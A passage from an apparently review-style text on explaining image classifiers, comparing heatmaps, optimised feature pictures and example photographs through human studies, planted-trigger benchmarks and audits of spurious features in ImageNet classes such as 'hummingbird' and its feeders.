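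They then applied the method to freight cars and passenger cars in ImageNet, without planting anything. It found graffiti, which Neuhaus and colleagues had already reported for freight cars, and rail tracks, which nobody had reported. The label "tracks" was misleading, because the edits produced a view down a receding track, often with no car. The classifier classified these empty tracks as freight cars, but it had only two classes to choose from, and one with a thousand classes might classify them differently.

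The shortcut also caused few errors on ordinary photographs. Among those with tracks, the classifier misclassified one of 28 freight cars and one of 17 passenger cars. Retraining it on the tracks counterfactuals raised its accuracy, averaged over photographs of each class with and without tracks, from 96.4% to 97.2%. The planted water jet was a more serious fault, and a similar repair of the fireboat classifier raised its average from 95.5% to 98.1%.

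The separation of concepts is far from perfect. Bender and colleagues acknowledge that edits to ImageNet photographs often recompose the whole scene instead of adding tracks, so the analyst again has several changes to choose from. Some of the dictionary's directions don't match anything a person would recognise, and the final check can confirm only that the intended number changed. The first author decided which of the ImageNet concepts were spurious, and no blinded study has tested whether other people would agree.

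### Scores for counterfactuals

Researchers often use automatic scores to compare counterfactual methods, such as how many features changed or how close the result is to real examples. Liedeker, Ell and colleagues (2026), in *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?*, tested seven of these scores against the judgements of 167 people. The explanations were tables, not images, and showed, for example, which attributes of a mushroom would have to change for a classifier to call it poisonous instead of edible. Each of 85 explanations received about 24 sets of ratings for qualities such as how plausible and satisfying it was.

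Across all three datasets, only the trust score had a significant correlation with the combined rating. This score compares the changed example's distance from its new class with its distance from other classes. Its correlation was 0.307, so it accounted for about 9% of the variation in the ratings. The other six scores had correlations between -0.1 and 0.1. Several scores correlated negatively with the ratings for mushrooms but positively for obesity levels, so a score that seems to work for one task may fail on another. Combining the scores didn't reliably help. The study was too small to rule out weak relationships, and the results may not carry over to images.

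Image counterfactuals also call for caution because a method can score well by changing the classifier's answer with painted-on masks and textures. On CelebA, the strongest gradient-based method often did this to faces, and it scored 96.5% on a measure of successful flips, compared with 58.9% for the method of Bender, Kunz and colleagues. Bender and his co-authors prefer to retrain the classifier on the counterfactuals and measure how much it improves on photographs without the spurious correlation. By that measure their method did better on CelebA, removing about 36% of the remaining error compared with 23%. On tissue slides the figures were 35% and 22%, but that difference is less certain because their result varied by about 10 points between runs and the other method had only one run.

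## What people learn from each kind of picture

Liedeker and colleagues found that automatic scores were a poor guide to people's opinions of an explanation. Those opinions are also a poor guide to what people have learned from it. Someone can find a picture clear and still be unable to predict how the classifier will respond to the next photograph. Both heatmaps and optimised pictures do much worse in tests of people's understanding than in people's ratings.

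### Ratings

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (March 2026), Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi showed plain gradient heatmaps to 65 graduate students with at least a year's experience in computer vision. The heatmaps came from three kinds of classifier: an ordinary one, a robust one, and a robust one with an added step that blurs the activation maps inside the network. Each student rated 60 heatmaps, of clothing pictures and of small photographs from CIFAR-10, without knowing which classifier had produced them. They scored each heatmap from 1 to 5 on whether it gave enough information to understand the decision and whether it led them to trust the classification. At the end, they chose which of three heatmaps of the same image was easiest to understand.

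| Classifier | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Enough information | Trust | Chosen as most comprehensible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 90.9% | 2.08 | 2.02 | 15% |
| Robust | 80.5% | 2.99 | 3.08 | 27% |
| Robust, with blurring | 80.8% | 3.33 | 3.14 | 58% |

The students put the least trust in the classifier that was right most often. The robust classifiers are much more accurate on deliberately altered images, but the students had no way of knowing that. The heatmaps were also about equally faithful. Bhusal and colleagues removed each heatmap's highest-ranked pixels and measured how fast accuracy fell. On CIFAR-10, the three scores were 0.20, 0.23 and 0.24 (higher is better), while the ratings rose by more than a full point.

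The students called the ordinary classifier's maps too noisy and praised the blurred version for matching the object better. Their comments suggest that they were rating how well the maps matched the object, which a heatmap can do without being faithful.

People have also rated optimised pictures. Görgün and colleagues report that participants in a user study favoured VITAL, their method of matching the activations of real photographs. Zhou and colleagues' raters found MACO's pictures much less clear than those made with a diffusion model. High ratings are especially hard to interpret for a class logit, because viewers already know what the class looks like. They can recognise a good picture of a husky without learning whether the classifier uses the fur, the eyes or the snow.

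### Choosing the photograph that activates a unit

A better test is to have people predict something about the network. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) did this for units inside InceptionV1. On each question, a person saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that barely activated it. They also saw two new photographs, one that activated the unit very strongly and one that barely activated it, and had to pick the one with the higher activation. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

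The reference images were either optimised pictures, made with the standard method from *Feature Visualization*, or photographs from ImageNet. Borowski and colleagues intended the photographs as a simple baseline for the optimised pictures to beat. In the first experiment, ten people got 82% right with optimised pictures, 92% with photographs, and close to 50% with no reference images. If they guessed whenever they didn't recognise the feature, they recognised it about 64% of the time with optimised pictures and 84% with photographs. They were also more confident with photographs and answered about 3.7 seconds faster.

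In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was wider, at 72% against 91%. With one reference image instead of eighteen, the figures were 64% and 73%. People who knew about neural networks did no better than people who didn't. The pictures did slightly but not significantly better for units that *Feature Visualization* had singled out as easy to interpret, so a bad choice of units doesn't explain the result.

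One objection is that photographs have an unfair advantage when the test images are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that analysts mostly want to know how a network handles photographs. A more serious weakness is that people can pass the test with the wrong idea of the feature. Suppose a unit responds to bird feeders, and nearly all the photographs that activate it also show a hummingbird. Someone who thinks the unit responds to hummingbirds will still pick the right photograph almost every time. Borowski and colleagues acknowledge that the choice is also easy because the two photographs come from opposite extremes of the unit's activation. They wanted to give people the best possible chance, so 82% is closer to an upper limit than to a typical result.

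### Predicting the effect of covering part of a photograph

Much of the same team then designed a test that separates a feature from the things around it. Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021), in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, one with a plain square where it lowered the activation most and the other with a plain square where it lowered the activation least. People had to choose the copy that still activated the unit more. Someone who knows the unit responds to feeders will choose the copy with the feeder showing, while someone who thinks it responds to hummingbirds may choose the wrong one.

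Optimised pictures are supposed to give this kind of knowledge better than photographs do, so they should have had an advantage. Zimmermann and colleagues tested five groups of 50 people online and asked each person 18 scored questions.

| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Optimised pictures | 67% |
| Photographs, a mixture of both, or partly blurred photographs | 66% to 67% |

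People scored 60% with no reference images because they could make sensible guesses. Always choosing the copy that shows more of the main object scores 63%, as does always choosing the copy whose square hides the plainest area. People who saw the optimised pictures scored about 4 points higher than these rules, which require no knowledge of the unit. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 points better than the online groups, so carelessness is not a good explanation for the low scores.

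The partly blurred photographs are the closest thing in this experiment to a heatmap. Zimmermann and colleagues covered each part of a photograph in turn to find the patch that affected the unit most, then blurred everything else. Although these images showed people exactly where to look, people did no better with them than with unblurred photographs.

The experiment has limits. The square was 90 pixels wide and took up about 16% of each 224 by 224 pixel photograph, so it could easily cover two features or only half of one. The margins of error were 3 to 5 points, so optimised pictures could still have a small advantage. People did better when the two squares had very different effects on the unit, so some questions may have been nearly impossible to answer. Zimmermann and colleagues also repeated the main comparison from the earlier study online, and people again did better with photographs.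 Photographs therefore seem to help people more than optimised pictures do when they have to match one photograph with another, but not when they have to identify the part that matters.

### Predicting a classifier's answers

Both of these studies concern single units, but an auditor usually wants to predict the whole classifier's answers. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) tested whether people learn to do that from heatmaps, in experiments with 1,150 participants. Each participant first studied photographs together with the classifier's answers and, in most groups, one kind of heatmap. They then predicted the classifier's answers for new photographs without heatmaps. If heatmaps had been shown during the test, participants could have worked out the answers from them without having learned anything about the classifier.

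The researchers scored each kind of heatmap with the ratio

$$\text{Utility} = \frac{\text{accuracy after training with heatmaps}}{\text{accuracy after training without them}},$$

taken over three rounds of training and testing. With Grad-CAM, people averaged 82.5% on the first task, compared with 61.6% for people who had trained without heatmaps, so its utility was 82.5/61.6 = 1.34. A control group got maps of whatever tends to catch a person's eye in a photograph, computed without the classifier.

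In the first of three tasks, a classifier told huskies from wolves by the background, such as snow or grass. In the second, a classifier sorted leaves into two groups that are hard for non-experts to tell apart. The third used ImageNet photographs, half of which the classifier had got wrong.

| Heatmap during training | Husky or wolf | Leaves | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
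| Plain gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Gradient times input | 1.06 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.15 | 1.11 | 0.98 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Occlusion | 1.22 | 1.10 | 0.92 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |

On the husky task, people only had to notice that the classifier was using the background. Grad-CAM's coarse patches are good enough for that, and probably easier to read than scattered pixels. Every method helped a little on the leaves, but none helped on ImageNet. The ImageNet figures below 1 don't establish that heatmaps did harm, since each group had only about 30 people and the control group also scored below 1.

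Colin and colleagues found that the usual measures of faithfulness did not predict when heatmaps would help people. Two better predictors were how complicated the heatmaps were and how hard it was to tell from them what the classifier was responding to. This fits the idea that heatmaps show where a feature is but not what it is. If a classifier separates two dog breeds by the texture of the face, its heatmaps will colour the face for both breeds, and studying them will not help anyone predict how it will classify another dog.

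Fel's doctoral thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), draws much the same conclusion. He writes that heatmaps can identify biases in simple settings but are of little use in complex ones. He considers two explanations, that heatmaps leave out what the classifier detects and that classifiers reason too differently from people. His work on MACO was partly a response to the first.

### Deciding whether a label is right

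Many people who look at heatmaps only want to know whether to believe the classifier. In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) asked 320 members of the public to judge whether an image classifier's labels were correct. Each person saw a photograph, the label given by the network ResNet-34, and the network's confidence in that label. Most people also saw either a heatmap or the three most similar training photographs of the predicted class.

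For comparison, the researchers used a rule that accepts a label whenever the network's confidence is above about 50%. On ordinary ImageNet photographs, the rule was right 80.79% of the time. People who saw only the confidence score got 84.79%, and people who also saw heatmaps got up to 88.77%.

One of the three kinds of heatmap came from a program that outlines the main object in a photograph without using the classifier. People given these outlines also beat the rule by at least about 6 points. At least some of the heatmaps' benefit may therefore come from drawing attention to the object rather than from showing how the classifier works.

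On photographs of 120 dog breeds, people scored 76.45%, below the rule's 81.14%. People who saw only the confidence score also fell below the rule, so the heatmaps alone don't explain the gap. Most of the people were not dog experts, so they probably overruled the network when it was right. People who saw similar training photographs scored 82.88%, slightly better than the rule.

The researchers also reported results for a harder set of photographs. A third had correct labels, a third had wrong labels, and the researchers had subtly altered the remaining third to fool the network.

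| Shown with the label and confidence | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.44% | 61.71% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.58% | 60.56% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.85% | 56.67% |
| Outline of the main object | 72.06% | 61.67% |
| Three similar training photographs | 76.08% | 57.20% |

Nguyen and colleagues found that on altered dog photographs, both heatmaps and similar photographs tended to make people agree with the network's mistakes. Extremal perturbation, a heatmap method that searches for the small area that best supports the class on its own, made people significantly less accurate than no heatmap did. So did the similar photographs, but Grad-CAM made no significant difference. Two thirds of the labels were wrong, and every group did worse than the roughly 67% that a person would have scored by rejecting every label in a representative sample.

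Eleven machine learning researchers also took the ImageNet test. The five who used Grad-CAM averaged 68.00%, and the six who used similar photographs averaged 76.67%. The sample is very small, but it gives no sign that expertise makes heatmaps more useful.

Nguyen and colleagues then checked whether people did better with heatmaps that fell on the object. Measures of how well a heatmap locates the object correlated at best weakly with people's accuracy (0.22), and in most cases hardly at all. This is another reason not to choose a heatmap method by how neatly it outlines objects.

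### Photographs as a rival

Example photographs did at least as well as optimised pictures in the tests of Borowski and Zimmermann, and usually better than heatmaps in the test of Nguyen and colleagues. They are also easy to find. An analyst runs the classifier on a collection of photographs, sorts them by the value of a unit or logit, and looks at the top few. It makes sense to do this before making heatmaps or optimised pictures.

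Photographs have two weaknesses that these tests mostly didn't expose. They can't show a feature that is missing from the collection, and they can't easily separate features that always appear together. *Feature Accentuation* partly tested the second weakness by choosing less typical images, and in that test the altered photographs helped people slightly more than the image that activated the unit most.

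### Planted faults

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), Casper, Li and colleagues tested whether pictures can reveal a feature that an auditor has never seen in a photograph. They planted 12 faults in a ResNet-50 classifier by retraining it on ImageNet with some false examples. Each fault had a trigger, a feature that made the classifier give a particular wrong answer. One trigger was a fork, which made the classifier answer "cicada".

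| Trigger | Example | Number of faults | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch pasted into the image | A smiley face makes any image a "bullfrog" | 4 | 92% to 98% |
| Style of the whole image | The texture of elephant skin makes any image "ice cream" | 4 | 82% to 100% |
| Object in an ordinary photograph | A fork makes it a "cicada" | 4 | 31% to 43% |

Half of the patch and style triggers worked on any image. The other half worked only on images of one class. For example, a green star made the classifier label a wallet as an orangutan. Because the researchers planted the faults, they know the right answer and can check a picture against it instead of relying on whether it looks plausible.

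One study tested 16 heatmap methods on two networks, using 100 images that contained a patch trigger. This is a generous test, because an auditor who already has such images has done most of the work of finding the trigger. Each heatmap's score was the correlation between its pixel values and a map with 1 on the patch and 0 everywhere else. Most methods had trouble beating an edge detector. Only occlusion beat it consistently, though the plain gradient and four others did modestly better than it on average.

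Correlation is a harsh measure, though. If a heatmap coloured only the eyes and mouth of the smiley face, a tenth of the patch, a person would find the trigger at once. But for a patch of 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, the correlation would be only about 0.30. The low scores show that the heatmaps didn't match the outline of the patch, but it is less clear how often they would have misled a person. The poor results compared with the edge detector are harder to explain by the harshness of the measure, since it applied to both.

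The researchers then tested nine methods that create or select images without access to any images containing the trigger. Four produce optimised pictures of the kind described earlier. Most of the others optimise a patch that changes the classifier's answer when pasted into photographs. For each method, a separate group of 100 people looked at ten images per fault and picked the trigger from eight options. Another 100 people saw the images from all nine methods, bringing the total to 1,000. Random guessing would be right 12.5% of the time.

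On average, no single method helped people find the trigger more than half of the time. These scores include lucky guesses. If 50% of answers are right and everyone who doesn't recognise the trigger guesses, about 43% of people recognised it. None of the methods worked for the style triggers. People who saw the images from all nine methods did best, but not by a statistically significant margin.

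Optimised pictures made with the Fourier parameterisation, the standard method, were among the least successful. Pictures of a class logit did much better when a small network generated them than when they were made with the Fourier parameterisation. An auditor who uses only the standard method could therefore miss a fault that another method would reveal.

Pictures of inner units were less useful than pictures of the logit itself. Casper and colleagues suggest that the network recognises a trigger through a pattern across many units, and that pictures of ten separate units add distracting features. This is a problem for any audit that examines units one at a time. The problem applies less clearly to the method of Neuhaus and colleagues, who used combinations of units and a robust classifier.

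The best results came from the optimised patches and from SNAFUE, a method that searches a large collection for natural patches that the network processes much like the optimised ones. SNAFUE also found faults that nobody had planted. Pasting a picture of a young child into a photograph of a tandem bicycle could make a classifier label it "tricycle", and pasting a cat into a photograph of an envelope could make it label the photograph "carton". These results are more convincing than an optimised picture alone, because the program tests each patch on the classifier and keeps only those that change its output.

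Casper and colleagues tested heatmaps and the other methods too differently for their study to show that optimised pictures work better than heatmaps. They measured the heatmaps by correlation, on patch triggers only and with no human readers, but measured the other methods by people's answers on all three types of trigger. A correlation of 0.3 can't be converted into a percentage of people who find a smiley face. The methods also had different information, since only the heatmaps came with images that contained the trigger.

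The results may overstate or understate how well these methods would work in real audits. Planted faults tend to be unusually strong, which makes them easier to find than natural ones, and a real auditor doesn't get a list of eight options. But an auditor can spend hours on a classifier and test each guess, which the people in these surveys couldn't do. Casper and colleagues doubt that failing their test is strong evidence against a method. They have also set up a competition for other teams to try new methods on the benchmark.

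Adebayo and colleagues had already tested in 2020 whether heatmaps help people find simple faults. According to Nguyen and colleagues, people relied heavily on the predicted labels and not on the heatmaps. Heatmaps failed in the 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues, but that task was harder than the one Casper's team set because the images lacked the planted signal.

### Missing comparisons

None of these studies gave heatmaps to one group of people and optimised pictures to a similar group for the same task. None gave people both, although many analysts would use a heatmap to find the important area and an optimised picture to work out what is in it. The two could easily be more useful together than alone, or the second could reinforce a wrong guess that people made from the first.

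The tests also cover different parts of the network. Borowski and Zimmermann tested optimised pictures of inner units, while Colin and Nguyen tested heatmaps for a classifier's final answers. Most experiments were done from 2020 to 2023 on older networks such as InceptionV1 and ResNet, so their results may not carry over to vision transformers or to newer methods that use diffusion models. The ratings from 2026 don't settle this because they didn't measure what people had learned.

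Casper and colleagues' planted faults would be a good basis for a fairer comparison. One group could get heatmaps, another optimised pictures, a third both, and a fourth example photographs. A fifth could get the output of an edge detector, to show how much people can work out without any information about the classifier. Everyone would first name the trigger in their own words and then predict the classifier's answers on new photographs, with and without the trigger. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 40% and 50% correct, each group would need to give about 390 independent answers.

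The choice of example photographs could decide the result. Casper and colleagues relabelled about one training image in 1,500 for each object trigger. ImageNet has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, so the "cicada" class would contain nearly 900 photographs of forks and about 1,300 of real cicadas. Anyone looking through those training photographs would quickly notice the forks, but someone with only clean test photographs would see only cicadas. Optimised pictures are most useful in the second case.

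## A worked audit of ImageNet classifiers

Neuhaus and colleagues used heatmaps and optimised pictures together to audit all 1,000 ImageNet classes, then tested their suspicions on real photographs. The class "hummingbird" is a good example of their procedure because another large audit of ImageNet missed the classifiers' use of feeders to recognise it.

### Splitting up the hummingbird logit

The audit begins with a robust ResNet-50 and the 2,048 units in its last layer but one. Neuhaus and colleagues multiply the value of each unit by its weight for the class:

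$$\psi_k(x)_j = w_{kj}\,\phi(x)_j .$$

These products add up to the logit, apart from a constant. A unit that varies a lot but has almost no weight for "hummingbird" therefore drops out of the analysis.

They compute the products for every training photograph of a hummingbird and apply principal component analysis, a standard method for finding the directions in which a set of measurements varies most. Each direction $v_l$ is a fixed combination of units, at right angles to all the others. Its contribution to the logit is

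$$\alpha_l(x) = \Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\Big)\Big(\sum_j v_{lj}\,\big[\psi_k(x)_j-(\bar\psi_k)_j\big]\Big),$$

where $v_{lj}$ is the direction's entry for unit $j$ and $\bar\psi_k$ is the average over the hummingbird photographs. The right-hand factor measures how far a photograph lies from the average along the direction. The left-hand factor is the sum of the direction's entries, and it converts that distance into points of logit. If a direction raises the contribution of one unit and lowers that of another by the same amount, its entries sum to zero and it has no effect on the logit.

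Suppose only two units contribute to the logit. One responds to the beak and adds 1 in every photograph. The other responds to the feeder and adds 3 in the 15% of photographs that contain one, so its average contribution is 0.45. The beak unit's contribution never varies, so the main direction consists of the feeder unit alone. Its component is 3 − 0.45 = 2.55 in a photograph with a feeder and −0.45 in one without. Adding the average total of 1.45 gives the logits, 4 with a feeder and 1 without.

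Ranking the units by variation puts the feeder first, but the beak would rank above it by average contribution. In the real audit, the feeder was the second component for "hummingbird".

### Starting from grey

For each of the 128 directions with the most variation, Neuhaus and colleagues optimise a picture:

$$z_l = g + \arg\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_2\le 30}\;\alpha_l(g+\delta).$$

Here $g$ is a plain grey image with every colour value at 0.5. Each of the 200 steps changes the pixels to increase the component, then pulls the image back if it is more than 30 away from $g$.

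Because the optimisation starts from a grey image, it must have produced any object in the picture. The feature attack of Singla and Feizi starts from a training photograph instead. If that photograph shows a hummingbird at a feeder, the bird is still there after the attack has strengthened the feeder, so a high hummingbird score could come from either the bird or the feeder. The optimised picture for the second hummingbird component shows a feeder and no bird, which suggests that a feeder alone may be enough to trigger the class.

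The suspicion is stronger if the classifier also gives such a picture a high probability of "hummingbird". The optimisation raises only one component of the logit, so it does not guarantee a high probability. Neuhaus and colleagues therefore keep the ten pictures per class with the highest probability. A component whose picture gets a low probability may still represent a spurious feature, but probably not one that is enough by itself to make the classifier predict the class.

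A grey-start picture can still be misread. The hummingbird picture also looks somewhat like red flowers, and many of the photographs that the component later picked out showed red flowers without any bird, so the label "feeder" alone would describe only part of the feature.

### Forty-five seconds a class

A machine learning researcher then looked at the ten components for each class. For each component, the screen showed the grey-start picture, the five training photographs with the highest value of that component, and a Grad-CAM heatmap for each of these six images. The heatmaps were computed for the component and not the whole logit. Those for the feeder component, for example, showed where that component was active, not everything that counted towards "hummingbird".

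The researcher marked a component as spurious only if the picture mainly showed something other than the class object, all five photographs contained the same thing, and the heatmaps fell mostly outside the object. Combining these kinds of evidence makes up for some of the weaknesses of each, because the heatmaps locate the response and the grey-start picture shows what produces it when there is no bird.

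Each class took about 45 seconds, so the whole of ImageNet took about 13 hours. The researcher marked 337 components. A second person checked them and removed 15, which left 322 spurious features in 233 classes. The second person reviewed only the marked components, so this check could not recover anything the researcher had missed.

### Salient ImageNet

Singla and Feizi had already searched ImageNet with a robust ResNet-50, but they relied mainly on heatmaps. For each class, they chose the five units with the highest average contribution to the logit. Online workers saw the five photographs that most activated each unit, along with heatmaps and versions altered by the feature attack. They decided whether the highlighted area was part of the main object, a separate object or background. A unit counted as spurious if at least three of five workers chose a separate object or background.

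Workers had instructions to use the altered photographs only when the heatmap covered more than one thing. In their written reasons, they used "highlighted", which referred to the heatmaps, more than 1,200 times and "amplified", which referred to the altered photographs, 29 times. The altered photographs therefore had little influence on the results, although the instructions probably explain much of the imbalance.

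The wording of the workers' instructions was also a problem. In an early trial, Singla and Feizi told workers that a spurious feature was one that could disappear without changing what the object is. Workers marked a dog's limbs as spurious, since a dog without visible limbs is still recognisable. The final version asked whether the feature was part of the object.

The first round covered 232 classes and found 160 spurious features. *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet* (Singla, Moayeri and Feizi, 2022) extended the audit to all 1,000 classes and brought the total to 630 features in 357 classes. For 15 classes, workers judged all five units to be spurious. One unit, which probably responds to mountains, was spurious for "ski" and "marmot" but core for "valley" and "volcano", so whether a feature is spurious depends on the class.

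| | Neuhaus and colleagues | Salient ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Examined for each class | Ten components | Five units |
| Basis for choosing them | Variation between photographs, then the probability of the grey-start picture | Average contribution to the logit |
| Main evidence | Picture, photographs and heatmaps together | Heatmaps |
| Decision | One researcher, with a second to check | Majority of five workers |
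| Marked as spurious | 322 of 10,000 | 630 of 5,000 |

Salient ImageNet marked any feature outside the object as spurious, whether or not the feature could trigger the class alone, so its larger total doesn't mean that its method is more sensitive. Its heatmaps were also less dependable for spurious features, which mattered most to the audit. Singla and colleagues asked workers whether a unit's heatmaps fell on the same thing in many photographs of the class. A majority said yes for 96.48% of the core features but only 86.83% of the spurious ones.

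### What each search could miss

Salient ImageNet doesn't list the feeder as a feature for "hummingbird". Neuhaus and colleagues found it among the top five components when they ran their own analysis on the network that Salient ImageNet used, so the choice of robust classifier doesn't explain the difference. Salient ImageNet's top five units for the class all responded to similar photographs. This is a natural result of ranking units by average contribution, because a feature in 15% of the photographs has a low average even if it has a large effect when present.

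Similar units also waste the workers' effort and can lead to contradictory labels. For "groom", four of the top five units responded to much the same photographs, but workers marked three of them as spurious and one as core, mostly by votes of three to two. The principal components for the same class separated the bride, the ceiling lights and the trees.

The principal components miss any feature that adds the same amount to the logit in every training photograph of a class. If the photographs all had the same background, for example, its contribution would be part of the average $\bar\psi_k$ and no component would represent it, whereas a ranking by average contribution could put it first. The strict criterion will also reject a feature that affects the score only alongside the object, because a picture of the feature alone, optimised from a grey image, would get a low probability.

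Examining lower-ranked units helps with either method. Singla and Feizi found more spurious features among the units ranked fourth and fifth than among those ranked higher, so five units per class were probably too few.

### Photographs of feeders without birds

Neither search shows that a feature is harmful in practice, because that requires photographs that contain the feature but not the object. Neuhaus and colleagues sorted the nine million photographs in OpenImages, a public collection, by the value of each component. Among the 625 highest-ranked photographs that the robust classifier assigned to the class, they looked for ones that did not show the object and that three ordinary classifiers also got wrong. They found 77 for "hummingbird" and 179 for "freight car", whose spurious feature is graffiti. OpenImages has few photographs of hummingbird feeders, so they searched the photo site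 Flickr for more.

Singla and Feizi tested their features differently, by adding random noise to the part of the photograph that the heatmap covered. For the class "drake", an ordinary ResNet-50 was right 95.4% of the time. Noise on any of the spurious regions, such as the water, lowered its accuracy by at least 41.5 points, while noise on a core region, such as the bird's head, lowered it by at most 4.6. This is good evidence that the classifier depends on the water, but an auditor looking for harmful features needs to know whether it would label an empty pond "drake", and the test doesn't show that.

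Neuhaus and colleagues built a test set called Spurious ImageNet from the photographs without the object. It covers 100 of their spurious features, each from a different class, with 75 photographs per feature. Two people had to agree that each photograph contained the feature but not the object.

### The score and what it hides

The score for a class is the chance that a random photograph of the object gets a higher probability for the class than a random photograph of the spurious feature alone. Suppose three photographs of hummingbirds get probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, and two photographs of empty feeders get 0.7 and 0.3. The hummingbird photograph gets the higher probability in five of the six possible pairs, so the score is 0.83. A classifier that ignores feeders should score 1, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

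The robust ResNet-50 averaged 0.630 over the 100 classes, while an ordinary ResNet-50 averaged 0.851. For "Band Aid" the robust model scored 0.246, so about three times out of four it gave the higher probability to the photograph without a plaster.

The score compares only the order of the probabilities, so a classifier can score well and still label most of the empty feeders "hummingbird". For "quill", whose spurious feature is handwriting, a large classifier scored 0.93 but labelled more than 70% of the photographs of handwriting "quill" (the paper gives both 71% and 76%). An audit should therefore report the share of wrong labels as well as the score.

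Many larger classifiers do better, partly because of their training data. A vision transformer trained only on the usual 1,000 classes scored 0.850, and one first trained on a bigger version of ImageNet scored 0.917. The bigger version includes bird feeders, flags and eucalyptus as classes, so training penalises the network for confusing them with hummingbirds, flagpoles and koalas.

### The repair

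Because the components add up to the logit, Neuhaus and colleagues can remove a spurious one without retraining:

$$f_k^{\text{fixed}}(x) = f_k(x) - \sum_{l\in\mathcal{S}_k}\max\{\alpha_l(x),\,0\},$$

where $\mathcal{S}_k$ is the set of spurious components for the class. If an image has a hummingbird logit of 12, of which the feeder component supplies 4, the repaired logit is 8. If the component is negative, the logit stays as it was.

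The repair raised the average score of the robust ResNet-50 from 0.630 to 0.763 and improved 95 of the 100 classes. The score for "bookshop", whose spurious feature is a shop front, rose from 0.332 to 0.932. Accuracy on ordinary test photographs fell from 57.4% to 56.8%. Neuhaus and colleagues consider some of this loss desirable, because in classes such as "puck" the object is often not visible in the test photograph, and the classifier had been right only because of the surroundings.

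For a different classifier, the repair needs a matching direction. Neuhaus and colleagues take the other classifier's weighted activations $\tilde\psi_k$ for the training photographs of the class and compute

$$b_l \;\propto\; \sum_{s}\big(\tilde\psi_k(x_s)-\bar{\tilde\psi}_k\big)\,\alpha_l(x_s).$$

When the robust classifier detects a strong feeder component in a photograph, that photograph pulls the direction $b_l$ towards whatever the other classifier computes for it. The direction can also pick up anything else those photographs share, such as a garden background. The gains are much smaller here. The ordinary ResNet-50 went from 0.851 to 0.860 with no loss of accuracy, and most large classifiers gained less.

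### A test set made of mistakes

A photograph entered Spurious ImageNet only if at least two of four chosen classifiers gave it the wrong label. The scores therefore can't show how often a feeder causes a classifier to make a mistake. Suppose at least two of the four give the wrong label to only 2% of photographs of feeders without birds. A collection of 4,000 such photographs would still supply 80 mislabelled ones, enough to fill the 75 places, and the finished set would make it look as though feeders nearly always caused errors.

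The filter also makes comparisons between classifiers less fair. The robust ResNet-50 was one of the four classifiers it used, so the test set contains many of that model's mistakes. A classifier with different weaknesses can score well because nobody collected the photographs that fool it. The repair also has an advantage, because the same components are used to rank photographs for the test set and to determine what the repair subtracts.

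As a small check on this, Neuhaus and colleagues collected ten photographs of the spurious feature alone for each of three classes, without consulting any classifier or component.

| Class and feature | Wrong labels before the repair | Wrong labels after | Average probability of the class before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hummingbird: feeder | 6 of 10 | 3 of 10 | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Gondola: buildings and canal | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 0.61, 0.13 |
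| Flagpole: US flag | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 0.70, 0.05 |

These 30 photographs are better evidence about the size of the fault than the 7,500 in the test set, but they are too few for a precise figure. The classifier made mistakes on six of the ten photographs of feeders, so its true error rate for feeders could be anywhere from about a quarter to nearly nine tenths. The check covers only the robust classifier, so the rate for an ordinary classifier is still unknown.

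### Is a robust classifier a fair guide?

The whole search depends on a robust classifier, and that may exaggerate the problem. Singla and colleagues added noise either to the object or to everything around it, and measured accuracy in both cases. If $a_C$ is the accuracy with noise around the object and $a_S$ the accuracy with noise on the object, their score is

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C-a_S}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}, \qquad \bar a = \frac{a_C+a_S}{2}.$$

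The denominator is the largest gap possible for a classifier with that average accuracy, so a classifier gains no advantage just by tolerating noise well. With accuracies of 70% and 50%, the score is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A higher score means that the classifier relies more on the object. Robust training lowered the average score for ResNets from 0.44 to 0.38. The robust ResNet-50's low result on Spurious ImageNet supports this finding, but it is weaker evidence because that model was used in choosing the photographs.

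The two test sets give different results for transformers. Singla and colleagues report an average score of 0.23 for transformers and 0.41 for convolutional networks such as ResNet, and conclude that transformers rely more on spurious features. Neuhaus and colleagues find no clear difference between the two designs. The object outlines in the noise test come from a ResNet's activation maps, so a transformer that recognises a bird by a part outside the outline would get a score that is too low. Photographs of the feature alone avoid this problem, so an analyst should test a transformer directly rather than assume it is better or worse.

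### Finding features without a robust classifier

*SALVE* (Flovik, 2025) uses a sparse autoencoder to look for features inside the ordinary classifier. The autoencoder is a small extra network that learns to express the classifier's activations as a sum of a few directions from a learned list. Because only a few directions are active for any one image, each tends to represent one visual property.

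Flovik examines each direction with an optimised picture and a form of Grad-CAM that explains the direction instead of the class. In a ResNet-18 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, optimising a picture for the main "golf ball" direction turned random noise into round objects with a golf ball's texture. On a photograph of a golf ball, heatmaps for weaker directions highlighted parts of the club. The club would be a spurious feature if the classifier used it as evidence for the ball.

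To find out whether a direction matters, Flovik weakens it in the classifier's final weights:

$$w'_{ij} = w_{ij}\,\max(0,\;1-\alpha\,|c_j|),$$

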